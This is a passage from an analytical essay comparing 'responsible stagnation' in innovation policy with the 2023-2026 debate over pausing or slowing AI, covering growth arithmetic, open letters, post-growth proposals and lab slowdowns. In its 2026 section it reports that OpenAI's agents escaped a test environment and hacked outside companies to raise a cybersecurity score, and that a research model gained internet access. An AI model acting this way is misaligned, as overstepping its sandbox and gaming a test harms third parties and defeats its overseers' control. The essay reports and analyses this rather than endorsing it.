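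By then the policy that de Saille and Medvecky had criticised was fading. Horizon 2020 had ended, and in its successor, Horizon Europe, the Commission was to "mainstream" RRI, or spread it through the whole programme. Albertson and colleagues searched a 2019 planning document for Horizon Europe and found "growth" 46 times, "co-design" 10 times and RRI not at all. Counting words is a crude method, and co-design, in which users help to shape a technology, is close to what RRI called inclusion. Even so, growth remained prominent after the RRI label had disappeared. The critics' preferred explanation, that RRI was too timid about growth, does not account for this, since a policy so well adapted to growth should have been easy to keep.

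Evidence of how the growth bias affects work inside projects, which Blok and Lemmens had lacked, also began to appear. *Responsible Innovation (RI) in the midst of an innovation crisis*, an editorial by von Schomberg and Blok (2020), describes a study by Frost, Braun and Kropp of people trying to combine RI with what they expected the market to require. The participants assumed that a result had to be marketable before it could serve any other aim.

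Researchers have since moved from responsible stagnation to "post-growth" innovation. Pansera, Lloveras and Fressoli (2025), in *Innovation beyond growth*, criticise an "innovate or die" mania and want to separate innovation from growth altogether. The EU still funds some of the critics. Pansera, who co-wrote the 2020 book, leads a project with a grant from the European Research Council, according to Mont (2025), in *Rethinking innovation, control, and care in a post-growth world*. Frahm and Doezema (2025), in *From Growth to Governance*, think that degrowth writers miss something by concentrating on growth. They see EU officials relying increasingly on "social fixes" for the environmental effects of technology in plans for a joint green and digital transition.

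Felix van Hoften and Rob van der Rijt, researchers at BUas, a Dutch university of applied sciences, go much further than de Saille and Medvecky. In an article that BUas describes in *Only innovation that serves people and planet*, they argue that every innovation must help reduce the use of raw materials and energy in a fair and democratic way, and that innovations that don't should not reach the market. Taken literally, this rule would exclude a new medicine that took more energy to make than the old one.

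### Existing hazards and poor countries

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had already objected to rules of this kind in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that if trying new things becomes more expensive, people will depart less often from existing practices, which may be dangerous, and the hazards that a new product would have reduced will go on causing harm. *The Luddites' Veto*, an attack on RRI in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, applies this argument to de Saille and Medvecky, among others.

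Reason adds that people are poor judges of a technology they have not yet used. In a 1969 poll most Americans thought that babies conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) would be "against God's will", and in the 1970s the US government suspended federal funding for the research. A month after the first IVF baby was born in 1978, 60 per cent approved. If public consultation had settled the matter ten years earlier, millions of children would not exist. Opinion changed because researchers had gone ahead, so a worldwide halt might have prolonged the ignorance that made a halt seem justified.

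This is a serious problem for RI, which relies on asking people early. But Reason chooses technologies that met early hostility and turned out well, such as cars, the contraceptive pill and IVF. A fair selection would also include products that people were right to distrust. The article also exaggerates what RI demands. De Saille and Medvecky wrote that RI calls for assessing an innovation's effects on values and social relations, but Reason turns this into a duty to prove that the effects will be small.

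Wildavsky's objection is strongest where the halted work might have reduced a danger that people already face. It hardly applies to human cloning, but it does apply to animal experiments, since stricter limits could delay a treatment, and to SPICE, because the planet is warming whether or not anyone studies how to cool it. De Saille and Medvecky agree with Jones that failing to innovate can be hugely irresponsible, but they offer no rule for comparing the harm a product might do with the harm it might prevent. Wildavsky preferred trial and error, but that works only if people can survive and correct the error.

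The next objection is that poor countries need growth. Reason notes that the share of people in absolute poverty fell from 85 per cent in 1820 to less than 9 per cent, while output per person rose many times over. De Saille and Medvecky concede that stagnation would be a disaster where most people's basic needs are not met, and they recommend a steady state only for rich nations. Van den Bergh likewise thinks growth is good for some countries and in some periods.

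The concession leaves a problem, because poor countries use technology that rich ones develop. Reason cites a review of studies which found that genetically modified crops had raised yields by 22 per cent and farmers' profits by 68 per cent, with larger gains in developing countries. If European laboratories had given up this research because Europeans already had enough to eat, farmers elsewhere would have lost some of these gains.

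Pansera and Owen (2016) give a different answer in *Innovation for de-growth*, a study of the Kerala Science Literature Movement in southern India, whose members treat technology as a means to autonomy and political change and do not make growth a priority. They conclude that such alternatives can exist alongside market-led innovation. This is good evidence against assuming that everyone in a poor country wants what a development agency wants for them. But the movement exists alongside a market economy, so it does not show that a poor region could do without one. The farmers in Hassan, in the neighbouring state, preferred timber and wages because they paid better.

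### The word "stagnation"

Even sympathetic readers disliked the name. Fondazione Bassetti, reviewing the 2020 book, wrote that "stagnation" suggests hopelessness, poverty and neglect, and does not reflect what the book proposes. Falkenberg thought the writers were really widening the idea of responsible innovation, and that they often used "stagnation" for things nobody would normally call stagnation.

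The writers reply that rich economies have been stagnating for decades, so it is more honest to ask how to act responsibly in that condition than to promise an escape from it. This is a reasonable account of slow growth, but it changes the meaning of "responsible stagnation". In 2016 the phrase referred to something people would choose for one line of products, whereas here it refers to living with a slow economy that they did not choose.

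The name also invites a confusion that Daly (2008) tried to prevent. In *A Steady-State Economy*, he insisted that a steady-state economy is very different from "a failed growth economy", and "stagnation" is the ordinary word for the failed kind. Van den Bergh had made a similar complaint about "degrowth", which he feared would appeal only to people already convinced. De Saille and Medvecky chose their phrase to fill an empty corner of a diagram, but by the end of their paper they suggested that the diagram might have to be discarded.

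## Growth and the debate over pausing or slowing AI, 2023 to 2026

The word "pause" confuses arguments about AI much as "stagnation" confused arguments about innovation, because people use it for decisions of very different sizes. It can mean that a company drops one system and builds another, that researchers or governments halt a whole line of research, such as the training of larger models, or that a society forgoes economic growth. Many advocates of an AI pause want to halt a line of research but still want as much economic growth as possible.

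Responsible innovation has played little part in this debate. Neither the best-known open letter nor the replies to it mention it by name. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) brought post-growth economics into the debate with *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, and found only two earlier studies that linked the field to AI. The comparison between an AI pause and responsible stagnation therefore comes from outside the debate, and the people in it might not accept it.

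### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in 2023. The letter has more than 31,000 signatures. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. GPT-4 and weaker systems could stay in use, and the institute stated that it did not want "a pause on AI development in general".

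This proposal to briefly halt one line of research did not question growth. The writers looked forward to an "AI summer" in which people would "reap the rewards" of existing systems. The Future of Life Institute cited Asilomar as a precedent in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) and argued that stepping back can speed up progress later.

The letter also set a much more demanding condition, that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". Meeting that condition could take far longer than six months, and the letter did not explain what should happen if the six months ended without such confidence. De Hoop and colleagues had left the same question open for disputed projects in general.

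Critics replied that a pause would sacrifice benefits and help rivals. In *AI's Great "Pause" Debate* (2023), Daniel Castro of ITIF, an industry-funded American think tank, pointed to AI's "social and economic benefits" and warned that China would gain an advantage. In the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, Orrell, Thierer and Meserole expected AI to help doctors detect strokes and cancers earlier and to make energy cheaper. They also recalled that the Soviet Union had ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead with its own programme.

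The argument about lost benefits is weak against this letter, which would have left existing medical software alone. Orrell and his co-writers also expected many applications to take years to reach users, so a six-month delay in training the largest models would have done less harm than it seems. The argument about rivals is stronger. The institute answered that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, but this holds only if the pause ends on time. The longer it takes to become confident about safety, the less reassuring that answer is to anyone who worries about China.

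### What a delay would cost

In *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, Matthew Barnett says he thinks that supporting technology and growth but making an exception for AI will become less credible as AI accounts for more of growth. Simple growth models predict that AI able to replace human labour will raise growth rates tenfold or more. AI would then drive most new technology and most improvements in living standards, and stopping it would be like stopping technology itself. On this view, halting AI research would increasingly mean forgoing growth. Barnett compares a pause today to pausing electricity in 1880.

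Some arithmetic shows how much is at stake if the premise is right. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and AI raises its growth from 2 to 20 per cent. After ten years:

- With no delay, output is 100 × 1.20¹⁰ ≈ 619.
- With a one-year delay, it is 100 × 1.02 × 1.20⁹ ≈ 526.
- With a permanent ban, it is 100 × 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 122.

The delay leaves output 15 per cent lower in year ten and in every later year while growth stays at 20 per cent. That is a huge amount of money, but the delayed economy reaches 619 only about eleven months later. The permanent ban lowers output by about 80 per cent. Barnett's premise is therefore a much stronger objection to a ban than to a temporary pause.

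The figures also leave out the purpose of the pause. Someone who believes that a year of safety research would noticeably reduce the chance of AI killing everyone has good reason to accept 526. A supporter of a-growth would count as a loss any medicines or poverty relief that the missing 15 per cent would have paid for, but not the 15 per cent itself.

It is uncertain how much AI will speed up growth. The economist Charles Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, writes that growth in the United States has stayed at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years. He thinks AI could well raise it, but expects "weak links" to slow the acceleration. People have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because the tasks that computers cannot do hold back the rest. The blog Conversable Economist titled its summary of his article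 *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

Recent growth figures do not settle the matter either. Some people note that data-centre construction makes up much of recent US GDP growth, and conclude that growth would be far lower without it. The American commentator Matthew Yglesias objects that, without the boom, some of the workers and capital would have been employed elsewhere in the economy.

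Barnett's argument is about the future, so none of this refutes it. But if the cost of stopping rises every year, people who might want to stop have a reason to do it early, before much of the economy depends on AI. One of Asilomar's organisers gave a similar reason for acting before companies entered genetic engineering.

The cost of a pause also depends on what it stops. The 2023 letter would have let everyone go on using existing models, which is more like limiting the size of new generators than pausing electricity. A commenter on Barnett's essay predicted that even if AI stayed at its 2027 level, growth would exceed 5 per cent a year as firms applied it to robots and other uses. Barnett doubted this because he thought most advocates of a pause wanted to limit the supply of AI chips, which robot developers also need. Neither offered a model to support his view, but a limit on the largest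 training runs would preserve much of the economic benefit that a limit on chips would prevent.

Barnett also argues, on grounds other than growth, that AI's risks are not unique, because farming also destroyed the world that hunter-gatherers knew. He predicts that people and AI systems will coexist peacefully, and thinks that even if they did not, the lives of digital beings would still have value. He is "happy to take that trade". But most of the people whose lives are at stake have had no say in it, and RI's standard of inclusion calls for them to have one.

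### Moratoriums that become bans

In an earlier essay from 2023, Barnett distinguished short-lived moratoriums from those that become lasting law. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA. But a 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground became a treaty in 1963, and the bans on human cloning show no sign of ending. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a complete phase-out.

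Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance of a similar result for AI, meaning legal restrictions with no fixed end that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He expected governments to extend a temporary halt by default, because nobody can strictly prove that a new system is safe, especially if it might hide its intentions. He also thought a long halt would be hard to enforce. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if a ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, progress could cancel the increase within about a decade, and keeping AI from spreading might then require a worldwide police state.

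Governments would more likely give up the ban than build such a state, so a failed ban seems the greater danger. Barnett's point about default extension is harder to dismiss. He sees the possibility that a pause never ends as a reason against starting one, while de Hoop and colleagues think a process is defective if it can never end in stopping. A lasting halt may be right if developers have failed a test that everyone knew in advance, but if no possible evidence could end the halt, the word "pause" is misleading.

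### The economic alignment problem

Barnett sees growth as a reason to keep building AI, while O'Neill and colleagues see the pursuit of growth as part of the danger. They argue that the economy has its own "alignment problem", the term AI researchers use for the difficulty of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. In their view, companies competing for profit and speed have little reason to put safety or the environment first, and a society that wants endless growth will build AI to serve that aim. At worst, a superintelligent system would pursue growth itself and treat people as resources.

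Their remedies come from post-growth economics, which includes degrowth and Daly's steady state. They want to replace maximising with "satisficing", meeting several needs well enough without pushing any one aim to an extreme. Their guide is the Doughnut, the economist Kate Raworth's diagram of a space between minimum social needs and the limits of the planet. Governments could cap the energy or computing that data centres use. The main laboratories could become non-profits or public bodies, perhaps with an international institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Developers would favour AI tools that people use for particular problems over agents that make decisions for them. People who lost work could receive a guaranteed job, shorter working hours or a basic income.

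The argument about competition is convincing, but changing who owns the laboratories might not end the race. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and public laboratories in rival countries could compete just as hard. The idea that AI would adopt growth as a goal is less convincing. Developers train models to predict text and succeed at tasks, not to raise GDP, and O'Neill and colleagues do not explain how AI would acquire the aims of an economy. Satisficing is also an incomplete safeguard, since a system told to guarantee that everyone has enough might take drastic steps to make sure of it.

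A cap on energy would limit environmental damage more reliably than it would limit dangerous abilities. In data that O'Neill and colleagues collected for 2022 to 2024, the smallest model able to score above 60 per cent on a broad test of knowledge halved in size about every 3.3 months, or shrank to about a twelfth of its size in a year. The estimate rests on only five models, but it suggests that AI could become much more capable under a fixed cap. O'Neill and colleagues also think the risks would be much lower in a post-growth economy, but they have not modelled this and propose it as future work for economists who already model environmental and social effects.

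They do not call for a pause. They reject the belief that technological change is inevitable when describing post-growth thought, but later write that artificial general intelligence, a system that can do almost any intellectual task a human can, "is coming". They hope it could help societies plan production around people's needs. Their preference for tools over agents comes closest to responsible stagnation, because it would hold back one line of products while others continued. But they do not explain who would stop a company that kept building agents.

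### Slowing down in 2026

In 2026 leading AI companies called for ways to slow down. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic was the first, calling on 4 June for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism and warning that AI might soon be able to build its own successors with little human oversight. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

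Later that month, employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder pointed out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They said they made the request because every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

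OpenAI then slowed down alone. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, on its newest models for two weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that OpenAI also put its largest training run on hold, while Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. This was consistent with Anthropic's earlier position, since it had asked only for a way to coordinate a pause, but it shows that one company's restraint does little to bind another.

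OpenAI's next halt was broader, covering training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It began after a research model gained limited internet access. Training had resumed without live internet access by the time OpenAI described its new precautions in *Managing frontier AI risk* that November. A central system could now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

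During the same halt, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Newspapers disagreed about whether the release was delayed or cancelled, and the Otago Daily Times ran the headline *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). Either way, development continued, and by mid-November the research group Epoch AI had published tests of the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

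OpenAI made both decisions, and both were therefore delays in practice. It had promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it judged for itself when that condition was met. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the halt, goes further and recommends that developers produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. Like the stage gate in the SPICE project, this puts the burden on those who want to continue. But such a requirement will rarely end a project if the people who decide also want it to go ahead.

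On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Laboratories would agree on a limit and exceed it only after showing that they had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The plan therefore allows, in principle, for superintelligence never to be built, but it leaves that decision to the laboratories.

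Much would also depend on how they measured ability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but this does not directly show how an agent will behave when given a task. Earlier, in The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown.

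Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a firmer measure, a bill to stop the construction of data centres. Leicht objected in *Press Play To Continue* that this would crash the AI market. The bill comes closest of all these proposals to forgoing growth, because construction adds to GDP regardless of how people later use the computers.

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to an article in *Reason* that November, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress would thus be deciding that some AI should not be built, though only for the United States. The magazine objected that the bill would criminalise AI that people already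 use. If so, it would require exnovation as well as restraint, and users would have to give up products they rely on.

A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, with more than 134,000 signatures, also calls for a "prohibition" on superintelligence. But the signatories would lift it once there was broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in", so it is in effect a conditional pause. The demand for public support is closer to RI's principle of inclusion than to anything in the companies' plans. The statement does not specify who would judge whether the conditions had been met.

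Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think both enthusiasts and many of their critics focus too much on what AI can do. They expect how quickly people and organisations change to determine AI's effects. They think slowing down can provide valuable time, but that defending the status quo for its own sake blocks progress, and they cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. In Guston's terms this would be irresponsible stagnation, though they do not use the phrase. They want to reform institutions, for instance by speeding up drug trials, and to make society more resilient.

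Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so their plan leaves little room for not building them. Regulators, professions and other institutions would mostly decide how people use AI, not whether companies develop it. If they are right about the obstacles to change, AI will add to growth more slowly than Barnett expects, and a pause will sacrifice less growth. But their approach offers less protection against accidents during development. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies from a test environment, where regulators of AI products would not have encountered them.

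### Whether the companies can afford to stop

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a legal form similar to Patagonia's, so their directors may accept lower profits for the sake of safety. But Delaware law lets the directors decide how to balance profit against the public benefit, and only shareholders can sue to enforce their duty to do so, so the public cannot use this legal form to make a company stop.

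OpenAI has already accepted a modest cost for safety. According to The Next Web, the monitoring system OpenAI introduced alongside its August pause adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and the company has promised not to bill customers for the increase.

Dropping one system or halting a training run for a few weeks should also be affordable, since a company can use the same computers to serve customers with existing models. A halt of several years would be much harder to afford, because customers could move to a competitor that had kept developing new models. A coordinated pause would remove that threat, but companies would still have to pay for chips and data centres they had already ordered.
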